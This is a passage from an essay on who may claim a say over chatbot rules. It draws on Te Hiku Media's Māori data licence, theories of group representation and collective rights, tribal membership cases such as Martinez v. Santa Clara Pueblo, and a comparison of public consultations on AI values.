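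The staff needed recordings matched to written text to train a speech recogniser, so in 2018 they ran a public competition in which people read phrases aloud on a website. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech, according to a 2022 report by Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review*. These people were supplying material for a tool that a Māori organisation would run, rather than giving their opinions as they would in a poll.

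Foreign companies were interested in the recordings, but Te Hiku would not sell them or put them in the public domain. Anyone may use open data, but most Māori communities lack the engineers and computers that let a large technology company profit from it. Te Hiku instead wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Nobody owns the recordings in the ordinary commercial sense under this licence, and Te Hiku is their guardian. An outside organisation must ask before using them, and Te Hiku agrees only if the applicant respects Māori values, keeps to the uses that contributors consented to, and passes any benefits back to Māori.

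Both individuals and a group therefore made decisions. Each contributor chose whether to record her voice, and Te Hiku then decided who could use the collection. A contributor who wanted to sell her voice to a foreign company could make new recordings for it, but she could not release anyone else's.

The first model recognised te reo with about 86 per cent accuracy. Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku used, reports that accuracy had reached 92 per cent by 2024, and that a version for speakers who switch between Māori and English reached 82 per cent. Te Hiku has also built a pronunciation app for learners. The government supported this work with a grant of NZ$13 million over seven years. A people's control of its own system may therefore still depend on state money and foreign hardware.

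Te Hiku has shown that an Indigenous organisation can gather data with consent, turn down buyers and still build something useful. The project is weaker evidence about how to set a model's values, because a speech recogniser only turns sound into text. Te Hiku had to decide whose pronunciation to learn from and who could use the tool, but not what an assistant should tell a grieving user or whether it should discuss politics. A people that built a general chatbot would face all the questions in Claude's constitution, including those its own members disagree on.

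### Ownership, stewardship and outside partners

Indigenous authors want control for similar reasons but describe it differently. The first word in OCAP is "ownership", whereas Craig told Hill that information is a living taonga, or treasure, which people should steward and not own. Both approaches could deny a company access to the data. They might lead to different decisions if the company offered a good price, because an owner can usually sell, but a guardian would fail in her duty by selling a treasure outright.

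They also differ about sharing with outsiders. The AFN's 2025 resolution welcomes partnerships with respectful researchers, because building First Nations' own computing skills will take decades, and it calls for compensation and "responsible sharing". Craig is more suspicious. She expects companies to take Māori knowledge abroad and then sell it back to Māori. She is working with others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, on ways to return data and host it on their own land.

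Another question is how much technology a people should build. The webinar summarised in the Indigenous Data Alliance's *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) recommends small models that work offline and use only data the community controls. A small model is cheaper and safer to run but can do less. Chief Swampy's draft asks for federal money for First Nations computing and opposes new AI data centres on Treaty lands unless First Nations consent to or invite them. *Beneath the cloud, the land* (Hogan-Stacey, 2026) argues that digital sovereignty involves more than technical infrastructure. The United States alone has 575 federally recognised Tribes, and Morris expects there could be as many approaches. An agreement with one nation would give a developer no reason to think it had settled the matter for the others.

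### What other companies' models say about Māori

Te Hiku's licence binds only the people who accept it, and OpenAI did not need it to build Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022 and trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI classified 1,381 of those hours as Māori, more than four times as much as the competition had collected. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly that a foreign company had used the language without asking the people it came from. They could withhold their own recordings but could not control Māori speech that other people had put online.

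They have even less control over chatbots that talk about Māori. A chatbot can learn about Māori history and beliefs from English-language books, news reports and websites, without any recordings from Te Hiku. Craig's worry about companies selling knowledge back applies here too, since she mentions products that promise to tell Māori about their own whakapapa, or genealogy. If a chatbot got a tribe's genealogy wrong, a better Māori model from Te Hiku would not correct it. Most people who ask about Māori will use whichever chatbot they already have, and many of them live outside New Zealand.

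A people could try to influence those chatbots through an agreement with each developer. Te Hiku's recordings might help, because a company that wanted them would have to negotiate. Te Hiku could then ask for commitments on both the recordings and how the company's models treat Māori knowledge. But a company that can manage with what is already online has little reason to agree.

Legislation would not depend on the company's goodwill. In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the New Zealand government, recommended a commission to protect Māori knowledge and creative works. Under the proposal, anyone could object to a derogatory or offensive public use of this knowledge or these works. The guardians of a particular work or body of knowledge could also block its commercial use until the user consulted them and, where appropriate, obtained their consent. New Zealand has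 not enacted the scheme, and the tribunal did not design it for chatbots. If Parliament enacted the scheme and extended it to chatbots, guardians could challenge an AI company that sold answers based on restricted knowledge in New Zealand. They could not use the scheme to remove an accurate but unflattering answer about Māori politics, and the company might still give the restricted answers to users in other countries.

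## Who may speak for a group, and what protects members who disagree?

When a developer and a community negotiate a rule for a chatbot, one person usually speaks for thousands. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several kinds of representation, of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four. A representative may resemble the people she represents, act in their interests, or symbolise them, as a monarch symbolises a country. She may also hold her position through a procedure by which they authorise her and can hold her to account.

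A person can have one of these relationships without the others. A woman from the community of 20,000 in the earlier example resembles its members however the developer recruited her. A lawyer from the capital whom the community's council hired would have authority to speak for the community without resembling its members. A linguist who campaigns on her own to keep the winter stories offline might serve the community's interests without resembling its members or having authority to speak for them. As far as Anthropic has reported, most of the religious thinkers it invited resembled members of their religious communities but had no authority to speak for them.

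Mansbridge (1999) concedes at the outset of *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that resembling a group's members does not guarantee that someone will act for them. In the 1970s New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other American state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year, which attracted many older homemakers who did not want a political career. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, likewise concluded that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for Black people's tangible interests.

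### Why resemblance can still matter

Jane Mansbridge nevertheless defends giving some groups representatives of their own, as do the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Anne Phillips. Mansbridge argues that an assembly both adds up conflicting interests and works out what those interests are. A right-handed legislator can represent left-handed voters when interests are added up, because she will lose their votes if she ignores them. But before anyone can vote on the design of surgical instruments, somebody has to notice that they are awkward for left-handed surgeons, and a left-handed person is more likely to notice.

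Mansbridge calls interests "uncrystallized" when people have not yet put them into words and parties have taken no position on them. Senator Jesse Helms's 1993 amendment to a bill would have renewed the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and defeated it by persuading colleagues to change their votes. No voter had instructed her on the subject, which had not come up in her campaign. Interests in many chatbot rules are also uncrystallized, since few communities have debated what a model should say about them. A delegate will often have to react to a proposal her community has never discussed, and someone who shares the community's experience is more likely to react as other members would.

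Distrust is another reason for a group to be represented by one of its own members. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, a supporter of the Equal Rights Amendment, suggested wording modelled on the Fourteenth Amendment. The women campaigning for the amendment rejected his wording as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, and his young male aide had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks that they might have accepted the same advice from a woman senator, and that Bayh's clearer wording would very probably have won ratification, though nobody can test either claim. There is better evidence that the effect of distrust varies between groups. One study found that Black constituents were more likely to contact a Black representative than a white one, but a similar study found no such difference for women.

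Young adds that people in different social positions notice different things. People can share what she calls a "perspective" and still disagree about what to do. Two speakers of the minority language might both see at once that a chatbot had confused a winter story with a children's tale, then disagree about whether to correct or remove it. Phillips, in *The Politics of Presence* (1995), points out that voters choose between packages of ideas that parties have already assembled, so they can't vote for a concern that no party has included. A developer's questionnaire can exclude concerns in the same way.

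Young, Phillips and Mansbridge all set conditions on group representation. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young reserved special representation for oppressed or disadvantaged groups, and would give them public money to organise and a veto over policies that affect them directly. Phillips warned against relying only on having members of the group in office, because shared experience does not produce shared opinions and representatives must still answer for what they support. Mansbridge proposed asking whether fewer members of the group hold office than chance would produce, whether members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately made it hard or illegal for them to do so. If all three answers are yes, the group is a good candidate for special representation, but only until the barriers are gone.

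The minority-language speakers would pass if, for example, the state had once banned their language from schools and public offices. Video game players would not, even if few of them worked on AI rules, because nobody has kept them out of public life.

Mansbridge also asks how many representatives a group needs. In theory one person can supply a missing perspective, but a lone member may not dare to contradict everyone else and cannot show the disagreements within her own group. A developer could therefore invite four speakers of the language to the discussion but give them one vote between them, or less. The community would then be heard properly without the outsized voting power that equal seats give to small groups.

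### Who draws up the list of groups?

Reserved seats require a list of groups, and whoever writes it decides which identities count. The list can also encourage what Mansbridge calls essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential nature. For example, the claim that only a woman can represent women seems to imply that any woman can, whatever her class, race or politics.

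The political scientist Arend Lijphart distinguished between groups that a constitution fixes in advance and groups that form themselves. Lebanon fixed its groups in advance. For decades its parliament had six Christian members for every five Muslims, a ratio based on a 1932 census, and it moved to equal numbers only after an agreement in 1989. Under proportional representation, by contrast, any set of voters can form a party and win seats in line with its votes. Nobody has to assign citizens to a group, and a group wins fewer seats if its support falls. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* looks for electoral rules, such as caps on seats, that would give minorities extra representation without naming them in advance.

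Lijphart's alternative works well for large groups but poorly for small ones. To win one of twelve seats on a developer's panel, a self-formed group would need around a twelfth of the vote, or some 800,000 people in the example's country of 10 million. That is far more than the 20,000 speakers. The developer could instead offer a seat to any group that collected 5,000 signatures, which the speakers could manage. But other groups, such as a football club's supporters, could manage it too, and as many as 2,000 groups could qualify even if each person signed only once. Somebody would then need criteria like Mansbridge's to choose among them.

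New Zealand's Māori electorates offer a compromise, since the law names the group but Māori voters choose whether to enrol in them. A developer could likewise name the groups and let members opt in, with each seat expiring unless the group shows that it still needs one.

### What if the leaders silence their own members?

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that group rights can give more power to the men who already run a group. Many cultural rules govern home life, including marriage, child-rearing and inheritance, where women have the most at stake. Yet the leaders who negotiate with the state are often older men. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take a full part in any negotiation over a group's rights.

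Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who puts freedom of association first, shared some of these doubts but drew a different conclusion. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argued that groups are changeable associations whose elites and ordinary members often want different things, so a right held by the group tends to help whoever is in charge. But he thought the state should leave even illiberal groups alone as long as their members are free to leave. Okin later replied that the girls with the most reason to leave often have the least schooling, money and contact with the outside world.

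Kymlicka notes that critics accuse group rights, among other charges, of trapping people in groups and letting leaders restrict members' civil rights. He answers by distinguishing protections against outsiders from restrictions on insiders. A community may need such protections to survive beside a much larger society, whereas internal restrictions let it suppress dissent. *Public Participation and Minorities* similarly combines autonomy for groups with safeguards for women and for "minorities-within-minorities".

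Refusing to deal with leaders would not solve Okin's problem either. Every community has dissenters, so a developer that waited for unanimity would never negotiate with anyone, and its own staff would keep making the decisions. The developer would do better to find out which members of the community a proposed rule would restrict, and to hear from them as well as from the leaders.

### Groups with no council

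Some groups have no body that could appoint a delegate. More Armenians live outside Armenia than in it, and they have churches, parties and charities but no common government. If a developer wanted an Armenian view on how a chatbot should describe the genocide of 1915, Armenia's government could send someone. But Armenians in Los Angeles or Beirut did not elect that government, and they might fear that it would soften the wording to improve relations with Turkey.

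Disabled people, about 16 per cent of the world's population, have many organisations but often disagree about what they want. Some prefer "disabled people" and others "people with disabilities", while many Deaf people consider themselves a linguistic minority and not disabled. One representative for all of them could not settle which words a chatbot should use. The principle on disability rights that Anthropic adopted after its 2023 experiment came from a national sample, so no disability organisation negotiated it.

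A system of seats therefore rewards groups that are already organised, which may not be those most in need. Young's answer was to pay for disadvantaged groups to organise. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly requires states to consult disabled people through their representative organisations. The committee that monitors the convention distinguishes organisations that disabled people run themselves from charities that others run for them.

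A group can also contribute before it has a council, because its members can inform or advise a developer without a mandate. The group needs a delegate only when someone has to accept a compromise on behalf of the others.

### Julia Martinez and the Santa Clara Pueblo

Even a group with a council, a constitution and recognised powers can leave a member with nobody to speak for her. In 1939 the council of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico passed an ordinance that admitted the children of men who married outsiders as members but excluded the children of women who did. Two years later Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the Pueblo, and their daughter Audrey spoke Tewa, its traditional language, and took part in its religious ceremonies. But because the children were not members, they could not vote in Pueblo elections or inherit their mother's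 home, and they would have no right to stay on the Pueblo after she died.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975) describes how Martinez tried to get the Pueblo to recognise Audrey. She first asked in 1946, and from 1963 she pressed the case constantly, but her representative refused to raise it in the council. By custom the eight representatives spoke for the Pueblo's factions, so women who had married outsiders had no representative as a group. Martinez got the governor's permission to address the council herself, formed a committee with other women in her position, and had a special meeting of the whole Pueblo called. When all of this failed, she and Audrey sued.

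Both sides said they were defending the Pueblo's culture. The Pueblo argued that the ordinance reflected ancient custom, and the court agreed that kinship and residence had traditionally followed the male line. The council had passed the ordinance when a sudden rise in mixed marriages strained the Pueblo's resources. Martinez replied that the rule excluded children who spoke Tewa but admitted the children of men who had left, even though some of those children knew nothing of the Pueblo's customs. Before 1939 the council had considered each mixed marriage separately, so any fixed rule partly broke with tradition.

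The judge ruled for the Pueblo without deciding which side understood its culture better. He wrote that the people of Santa Clara should decide that, because they would have to live with the result. An outsider who overrode them, even for good reasons, would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed, holding that the Pueblo's interest in such a recent rule could not justify the discrimination.

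In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to one, without ruling on whether the ordinance was fair. A 1968 law required tribes to give everyone under their jurisdiction the equal protection of tribal law, but the only federal remedy it expressly provided was for people in detention. The majority concluded that Congress had deliberately left other disputes to the tribes' own institutions. Martinez therefore had a right that no federal court would enforce. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that this left enforcement of members' rights to "the very tribal authorities alleged to have violated them". At Santa Clara, the council that had passed the ordinance also heard appeals.

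The Pueblo itself eventually changed the rule. Its members voted overwhelmingly for a change, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), and the council repealed the ordinance in 2014. This was 36 years after the Supreme Court's ruling and 68 years after Martinez's first request, though supporters of the ruling can say that self-government worked. Repeal did not automatically admit the people the old rule had excluded. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026), anyone born since 18 December 2014 may join through either parent, with the council's approval. People born earlier who have one member parent must make a detailed application, which the council can reject without giving a reason, and no court may review its decision. The form asks whether the applicant has ever disobeyed the council, which gives anyone who hopes to join a reason to keep quiet about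 disagreements.

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman in a similar position in Canada, did find an outside body that would hear her. She lost her Indian status in 1970 because she married a non-Indian, though a Maliseet man who did the same would have kept his. After the marriage ended, she returned to the Tobique Reserve, but the band council gave registered Indians priority for housing and did not agree to provide her with a house. In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee applied a treaty article that protects a minority member's right to enjoy her culture "in community with the other members" of the group. It accepted that somebody must define who may live on a reserve, but found that excluding Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity.

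A Canadian statute excluded Lovelace, so the committee was not overruling a law the Maliseet had made themselves. Its test is still useful for a people's own rules, because it protects the group's survival but requires checking whether a particular restriction on a member is needed for that survival.

### A rite that some members want to question

Suppose the community of 20,000 has a rite in which girls fast and stay apart for four days. Outsiders may not watch. After strangers mock the rite online, the elected council asks the developer to make its chatbot refuse to discuss it with anyone. Some women who have been through the rite want to shorten the fast. A 15-year-old with diabetes wants to know whether she can fast safely and whether she may say no.

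The council's delegate has full authority to make the request, but the developer does not have to grant all of it. Refusing to describe the hidden parts of the rite mainly protects the community from outsiders. Refusing to discuss fasting, the law or members' own criticisms also restricts members, and the chatbot cannot reliably tell members from outsiders. The committee's test in *Lovelace* would support the first refusal much more easily than the second, since the community could keep its rite even if a girl learned that fasting with diabetes can be dangerous. However, if the chatbot refused only to describe the hidden parts, strangers could still use it to argue about the rite, which is part of what the council wanted to stop.

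A developer also has less reason to defer than the judge in New Mexico had. The judge left the Pueblo's rule as it was, but a developer that accepts the council's whole request would itself enforce the silence on people the council could not otherwise stop from asking. The developer can decline to enforce it without interfering in how the community conducts the rite.

Suppose also that the community has 14,000 adults, including 1,400 women under 30. The common safeguards for dissenters would help these women to very different degrees.

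| Safeguard | What it gives a dissenter | Its weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Elections within the group | A vote on who sits on the council | Young women are a tenth of the voters |
| Recall | A way to remove a delegate who ignores the members | Useless if most members support her |
| Published dissent | A place for the objection beside the delegate's position | In a small community, people may guess who wrote it |
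| Right of exit | Freedom from the community's own rules | The chatbot would refuse to answer her wherever she lived |
| Poll of members | Figures on how many disagree, and who they are | Nobody has to act on the result |

Elections, recall and referendums protect a majority from its leaders more than they protect a minority from the majority. The Pueblo of San Ildefonso, also in New Mexico, lets its people put any law to a binding referendum, but only if at least half the voters sign a petition, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Pueblo of San Ildefonso, New Mexico*. This is a strong check on a council that has lost its members' support, but under such a rule 1,400 women among 14,000 adults could not force a referendum unless thousands of others signed too.

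Leaving is usually hard as well. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), a member who wants to resign needs the council's approval, must leave her home on Pueblo land within 30 days, and can never rejoin. In the case of the rite, even the freedom to leave would not protect a member who disagrees. Kukathas's argument depends on people escaping a group's rules when they leave it, but a rule inside a widely used chatbot would still affect her in the capital.

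The overall result of a poll of members might hide the views of those most affected, just as the national result hid the community's views. If 70 per cent of the young women opposed the council's request and 20 per cent of the other adults did, only 25 per cent of the community would be opposed overall. Pollsters would again need to interview extra young women and report their answers separately, since a random sample of 400 adults from the community would include only about 40 of them.

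Members also need to be able to answer freely. *Isleta Pueblo set to change blood quantum standard after vote* (2016) reports that the pueblo's members voted 775 to 554 that year to lower the share of Isleta ancestry required for membership from a half to a quarter. Opponents told ICT, a Native American news outlet, that campaigners had spread false information and threatened elderly voters with consequences. These are the losing side's allegations, but they show why a poll about a sensitive rite should be secret, and why neither the council nor its critics should collect the answers.

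If the developer commissioned the poll on its own, it would be bypassing an elected government to question that government's citizens. It could avoid this by agreeing on the procedure with the council before negotiations began. An independent pollster would question members, the delegate would present the council's position, and any group of members could attach an unsigned dissent. The final text could include that dissent by printing a minority wording beside the main one, as Beltoft and colleagues propose. If the council refused any such procedure, the developer could still keep the hidden parts of the rite out of the chatbot's answers while letting it tell the 15-year-old what fasting could do to her.

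## Does a design show who holds the claim?

When a developer negotiates with a community's council and also polls its members, nobody can tell from this whether it thinks it owes a say over its chatbot to the community or to each member. Few organisers explain which they mean, and some may never have thought about it. The philosopher Michael Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, found that lawmakers also leave this question open. They confer rights "without bothering about the theoretical questions implied by their activity", and theorists work out afterwards who received them.

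### What equal votes and vetoes suggest

The obvious evidence is what a process counts. A poll that gives each person one equal vote satisfies anonymity, so whether a speaker belongs to the community makes no difference to the result. An organiser who believed that the community itself had a claim would presumably have recorded who belonged to it. By contrast, if twenty people can veto a rule that 980 others want, but only by acting together as a people, the organiser seems to think that the group matters apart from its size.

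This reasoning is somewhat persuasive, because whoever writes a rule decides what it leaves out. But organisers also consider cost when they choose a method. Anthropic picked a national sample in 2023 as a manageable first step, so the choice is weak evidence of who it thinks holds the claim.

A veto can also serve individuals. Will Kymlicka defends special rights for minorities without supposing that a culture matters apart from the people who live in it. People choose how to live from the options their culture offers. Members of a majority can usually rely on their culture because they win the votes on schools, holidays and official languages, but those votes can deprive members of a minority of theirs. A seat or a veto can make up for that disadvantage. On this argument, the 20,000 speakers might get a veto over the winter stories for reasons that all concern individual speakers.

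Equal votes are as compatible with a claim held by a group as with claims held by individuals. In a referendum on independence, for example, each person gets an equal vote on a claim that belongs to the people as a whole. Someone could similarly describe the 1,002 participants in Anthropic's experiment as a sample through which the American public expressed its will as a group.

An organiser might also hold a vote without recognising anyone's claim. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a defence of democracy that treats votes as evidence of the right answer. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that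 real voters meet these conditions, and they add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. But an organiser who relied on it would count votes equally to get an accurate answer, whether or not the voters had a claim to a say.

Judges face the same ambiguity. An Ontario law once required shops to close on Sundays but exempted merchants who kept the Sabbath on Saturday. Hartney notes that in a 1986 case, Justice Bertha Wilson of the Supreme Court of Canada described this exemption as a group right. Yet each merchant could decide alone whether to open, as one would expect if the exemption were an individual right that only members of a group have.

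Organisers could not use a vote to settle whether individuals or peoples hold the claim. Steingrüber and Baum point out that every democratic procedure depends on assumptions about who takes part and on what terms, and that some of the people affected could reasonably reject those assumptions. If a developer asked the public whether individuals or peoples should decide about the winter stories, it would first have to choose whether to count the answers by individual or by people.

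### Raz, Jones and a sceptic

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gave the most influential account of how individuals can hold a right together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his three conditions, which amount to this:

1. Some interest of human beings is weighty enough to put others under a duty.
2. It is an interest that people have, as members of a group, in a public good. Such a good is available to every member, and one member's enjoyment leaves no less for the others.
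3. No single member's interest in that good would justify the duty.

Suppose that following the winter rule places a burden of 5,000 points on everyone else, in user frustration and engineers' time, and benefits each speaker by one point. One speaker's interest could not justify the duty, but the combined interests of 20,000 speakers would outweigh the burden four to one. If the number of speakers fell to 4,000, the right would lapse, even though each of them cared as much as before. The points are a simplification, but Raz accepts that the existence and the strength of a collective right both depend on the size of the group.

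Some of the speakers' complaints would not fit this account. If one of the stories named an elder's dead child, the elder's interest in silence might be strong enough by itself to justify a right, which would then be hers alone.

Peter Jones, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes joint rights from the rights of a group as a body by whose moral standing they rest on. Joint rights rest on the standing of the individual members, while a body has a standing separate from theirs, much as a football club has an interest in winning even when that means dropping one of its members from the team.

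The distinction affects dissenters. Jones reasons that people cannot hold rights against themselves, so members who hold a right jointly can hold it only against outsiders. A council that wants a chatbot to stop the community's own members from discussing a rite must therefore claim that right for the community as a body.

Hartney denies that groups can have moral rights of either kind, though he accepts that a legal system can give them legal rights. He starts from value-individualism, the view that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and that groups have whatever value they add to those lives. In one note, he discusses pupils in a minority-language school who would do better if they adopted the majority's language, even though this might end the language community. He asks whether the community has an interest of its own here, or whether some members' interests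 conflict with those of the rest.

Value-individualism is a strong objection to rights that a group holds as a body, but a weaker one to joint rights, since Raz also starts from the interests of individuals. Even organised groups might keep some rights. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit accept much the same premise as Hartney, but conclude that such groups should have rights when those rights benefit individuals.

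Adina Preda argues against joint rights in *Group rights and shared interests*. She considers two ways in which sharing an interest could matter. Sharing might make the interest itself weightier, but she compares people with the same interest to an orchestra whose players all play one note, which only gets louder. Sharing might instead add more of the same value. Preda grants that this could justify a duty, but then the duty comes first and the right no longer explains it. Also, the people whose interests justify a right don't always hold it. For example, a journalist holds the right to protect her sources, though that right depends largely on the public's interest in news. Preda concludes that a supposed joint right is either a bundle of individual rights or the right of a group with an interest of its own.

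Individual rights work well for things that people can divide. Each cyclist might have a right to a fair share of public resources, and a city could satisfy thousands of such rights with one cycle path. But a chatbot either tells strangers the winter stories or does not. If each of the 20,000 speakers had a right to stop it, the developer would need permission from all of them, and one speaker could block it against the wishes of all the others. An individualist can avoid this by giving each speaker a right to an equal say in a common decision instead of a right to a particular result. She must then explain why only the speakers should decide, and not the country's other 9.98 million people as well. Her best answer is that the speakers would bear most of the harm from a wrong rule.

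### Whose claims do Gabriel and Keeling mean?

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling describe AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two popular aims, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither aim gives an AI system enough guidance when it deals with several parties, or takes seriously the need to justify the system's operation to the people it influences. They would align AI with principles that come from a fair process.

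In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling identify the parties as the AI assistant, its user, its developer and society. They want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to users. They warn that developers may favour users over everyone else, especially where the harm is thinly spread, and that assistants may be insensitive to local values.

Both warnings fit the winter stories, since a user in the capital gets the story and the speakers are harmed. Gabriel and Keeling also mention users who harm "groups of people". But a community is not one of the four parties, so the speakers would count as part of society. An individualist could read "society" as each affected person, considered separately. A defender of collective claims could add peoples as a fifth party and keep the rest of the account.

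LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be transparent and do exactly what its makers specified, yet still be misaligned because it serves some people at the expense of others. His stakeholders are "affected individuals or groups", so he does not choose between the two theories either. These accounts give a developer good reasons to justify itself to people who are not its users, but showing that it owes a justification to a people as such would take a further argument.

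Steingrüber and Baum focus on users. They quote Gabriel and Keeling's warning about "unjust value imposition or even domination" and interpret the danger mainly as coercion. In their example, an assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. They argue that this does not coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, so a market with many differently aligned systems would reduce the problem. Such a market would help the speakers no more than a separate default would, because strangers could still read the stories elsewhere.

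### Four tests of who holds a claim

The theories give different answers to four questions that anyone can ask about a process.

Suppose the developer learned exactly what every speaker wants and wrote the same rule that the community's council would have requested. It would owe the community nothing more if the speakers had a claim only to a rule that suited them. But if the community had a claim to decide, the developer would still have to ask, just as Sweden would not be entitled to write Norway's school curriculum even after a perfect poll of Norwegians.

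An individual can make the same complaint, since a surgeon who correctly predicts a patient's consent must still ask for it. The perfect poll therefore shows whether somebody has a claim to decide. It is evidence that the group holds that claim only if asking every member separately would not be enough.

The next test is whether members can waive the claim one by one. Suppose each speaker separately tells the developer that she doesn't mind the retelling. If the claims are individual, each speaker releases the developer from its duty to her, and no duty remains once they have all done so. Members who hold a claim jointly would have to waive it together, though it is hard to see who could complain once all 20,000 had agreed. If the community holds the claim as a body, the council might still refuse, much as shareholders cannot lend out a company's van by each giving the neighbours permission.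 This test can mislead, because people cannot waive some individual rights either, such as the right not to be a slave.

The number of claimants helps distinguish Raz's joint rights from individual claims and from claims that a people holds as a body. On Raz's account, the speakers' claim gets stronger as their number rises. An individual claim is as strong in a community of 20 as in one of 20,000, although a developer that ignores it wrongs more people in the larger one. A people that holds a claim as a body does not need large numbers. Few would say, for example, that Iceland has less right than India to govern itself. However, Jones thinks it implausible to ignore a linguistic minority's size when it asks for expensive public services.

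Finally, the theories differ on whether the claim outlasts a complete change of members. The developer might promise in 2027 to respect the winter rule. By 2127, hardly anyone who belonged to the community at the time of the promise will be alive. If the community holds the claim as a body, it would still be the party that received the promise. On the other theories, the people alive in 2127 would need claims of their own. The legal philosopher Dwight Newman objects that if members hold a right jointly, every birth or death changes who holds it. Jones replies that this may matter little in practice as long as new members have much the same interests as old ones.

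The theories differ more over old wrongs. Collectors printed the stories a century ago, and the community itself can say it was the victim only if it holds claims as a body. Hartney adds that a group can end because its members die or because they stop belonging to it, and that the two are morally different. If all the speakers gradually joined the majority, the community would end without anyone dying, and an individualist would ask which people, if any, were worse off.

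| Question | Individuals hold the claim | Members hold it jointly | The group holds it as a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a duty remain after a perfect poll? | At most, a duty to ask each person | Yes, if the claim is to decide together | Yes, a duty to ask the group's institutions |
| Can members waive it one by one? | Usually | No | No |
| Does it grow with headcount? | No | Yes | Not directly |
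| Does it outlast a complete change of members? | No, but newcomers have their own | Only as a similar claim with new holders | Yes |

### The tests applied to the designs

A claim puts someone else under a duty, but most of the organisers below did not accept a duty to adopt what they heard. The four middle columns therefore show how each set of rules would treat a claim if the organiser recognised one. The last column gives the organisers' or authors' own account.

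| Design | Duty to a group after a perfect poll? | Waivable one by one? | Grows with headcount? | Outlasts its members? | What the organisers say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | No | Yes | Only within an opinion group | No | They avoid claiming that the input "spoke for" any demographic group |
| CIP's ranking of AI risks | No | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI would consider the report and respond |
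| OpenAI's 2025 survey | No | Yes | Yes | No | No single person or institution should define ideal AI for everyone |
| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | No | Yes | Yes | No | A rule in the draft law was "in line with public expectations" |
| Tang's assemblies within language communities (proposed) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Each community should own its data and set its own terms |
| Living constitution for Denmark (proposed) | Yes, to the nation | No | No | Yes | A nation has a clear mandate and a defined public |
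| STELA | No | Yes | No | No | A dozen people cannot speak for a community |
| Anthropic's talks with religious thinkers | No | Yes | No | No | The talks "might inform" Claude's constitution |
| Faith-AI Covenant | Not yet | No, each organisation decides | No | Yes | Faith leaders deserve a voice partly because religions have billions of followers |
| Canada's National Council on AI | No | No claim to waive | No | No | Members advise, and ministers decide |
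| AI by All's nation-to-nation process (proposed) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Canada should design it with Indigenous governments and organisations |
| Te Hiku's licence | Yes | No, though contributors can make new recordings | No | Yes | Te Hiku is a guardian of the recordings |

The consultations that developers and governments have held mostly fit an individualist theory. Under four designs, a duty to a group would remain even after a perfect poll of individuals. Three of these are proposals. The fourth, Te Hiku's licence, is in use, but a Māori organisation wrote it, not an AI developer.

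Larger communities have more influence in several of the polls because they contain more voters. Raz would expect larger communities to have more influence if the claim were joint, but an individualist would expect the same, so we can infer little from headcount about who holds a claim in an ordinary poll.

In some rows, the organisers' description of a process suggests a different theory from the one its rules suggest. The Faith-AI Covenant is justified by reference to billions of followers, but organisations take part whatever their size. The name "public constitution" suggests a single collective author, but the 2023 vote counted people individually. The rules are better evidence, because an organiser can change its description of a process without changing anyone's power.

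### Opinion groups, nations and religious traditions

Group-aware consensus lets even the smaller cluster keep a statement out, but this doesn't show that the cluster has a claim as a group. Nobody owes the cluster anything after the vote, a member can leave it by voting differently, and it may disappear when Polis regroups the participants. Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus to guard against a tyranny of the majority, which is a reason to protect the individuals in a minority whether or not they form a group in any other sense.

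Jones's view of joint rights allows for an exception. He imagines a city whose heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest may be too slight to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all of them together may be enough, even though they share no history and have no council. Strangers in a Polis cluster could likewise hold a joint claim if they shared a weighty interest. Suppose most of them had chronic illnesses and wanted clearer medical warnings from chatbots. The claim to those warnings would belong to everyone with the same illnesses, including people in other clusters, and it would have existed before anyone ran the software. The cluster would be evidence that such a group exists.

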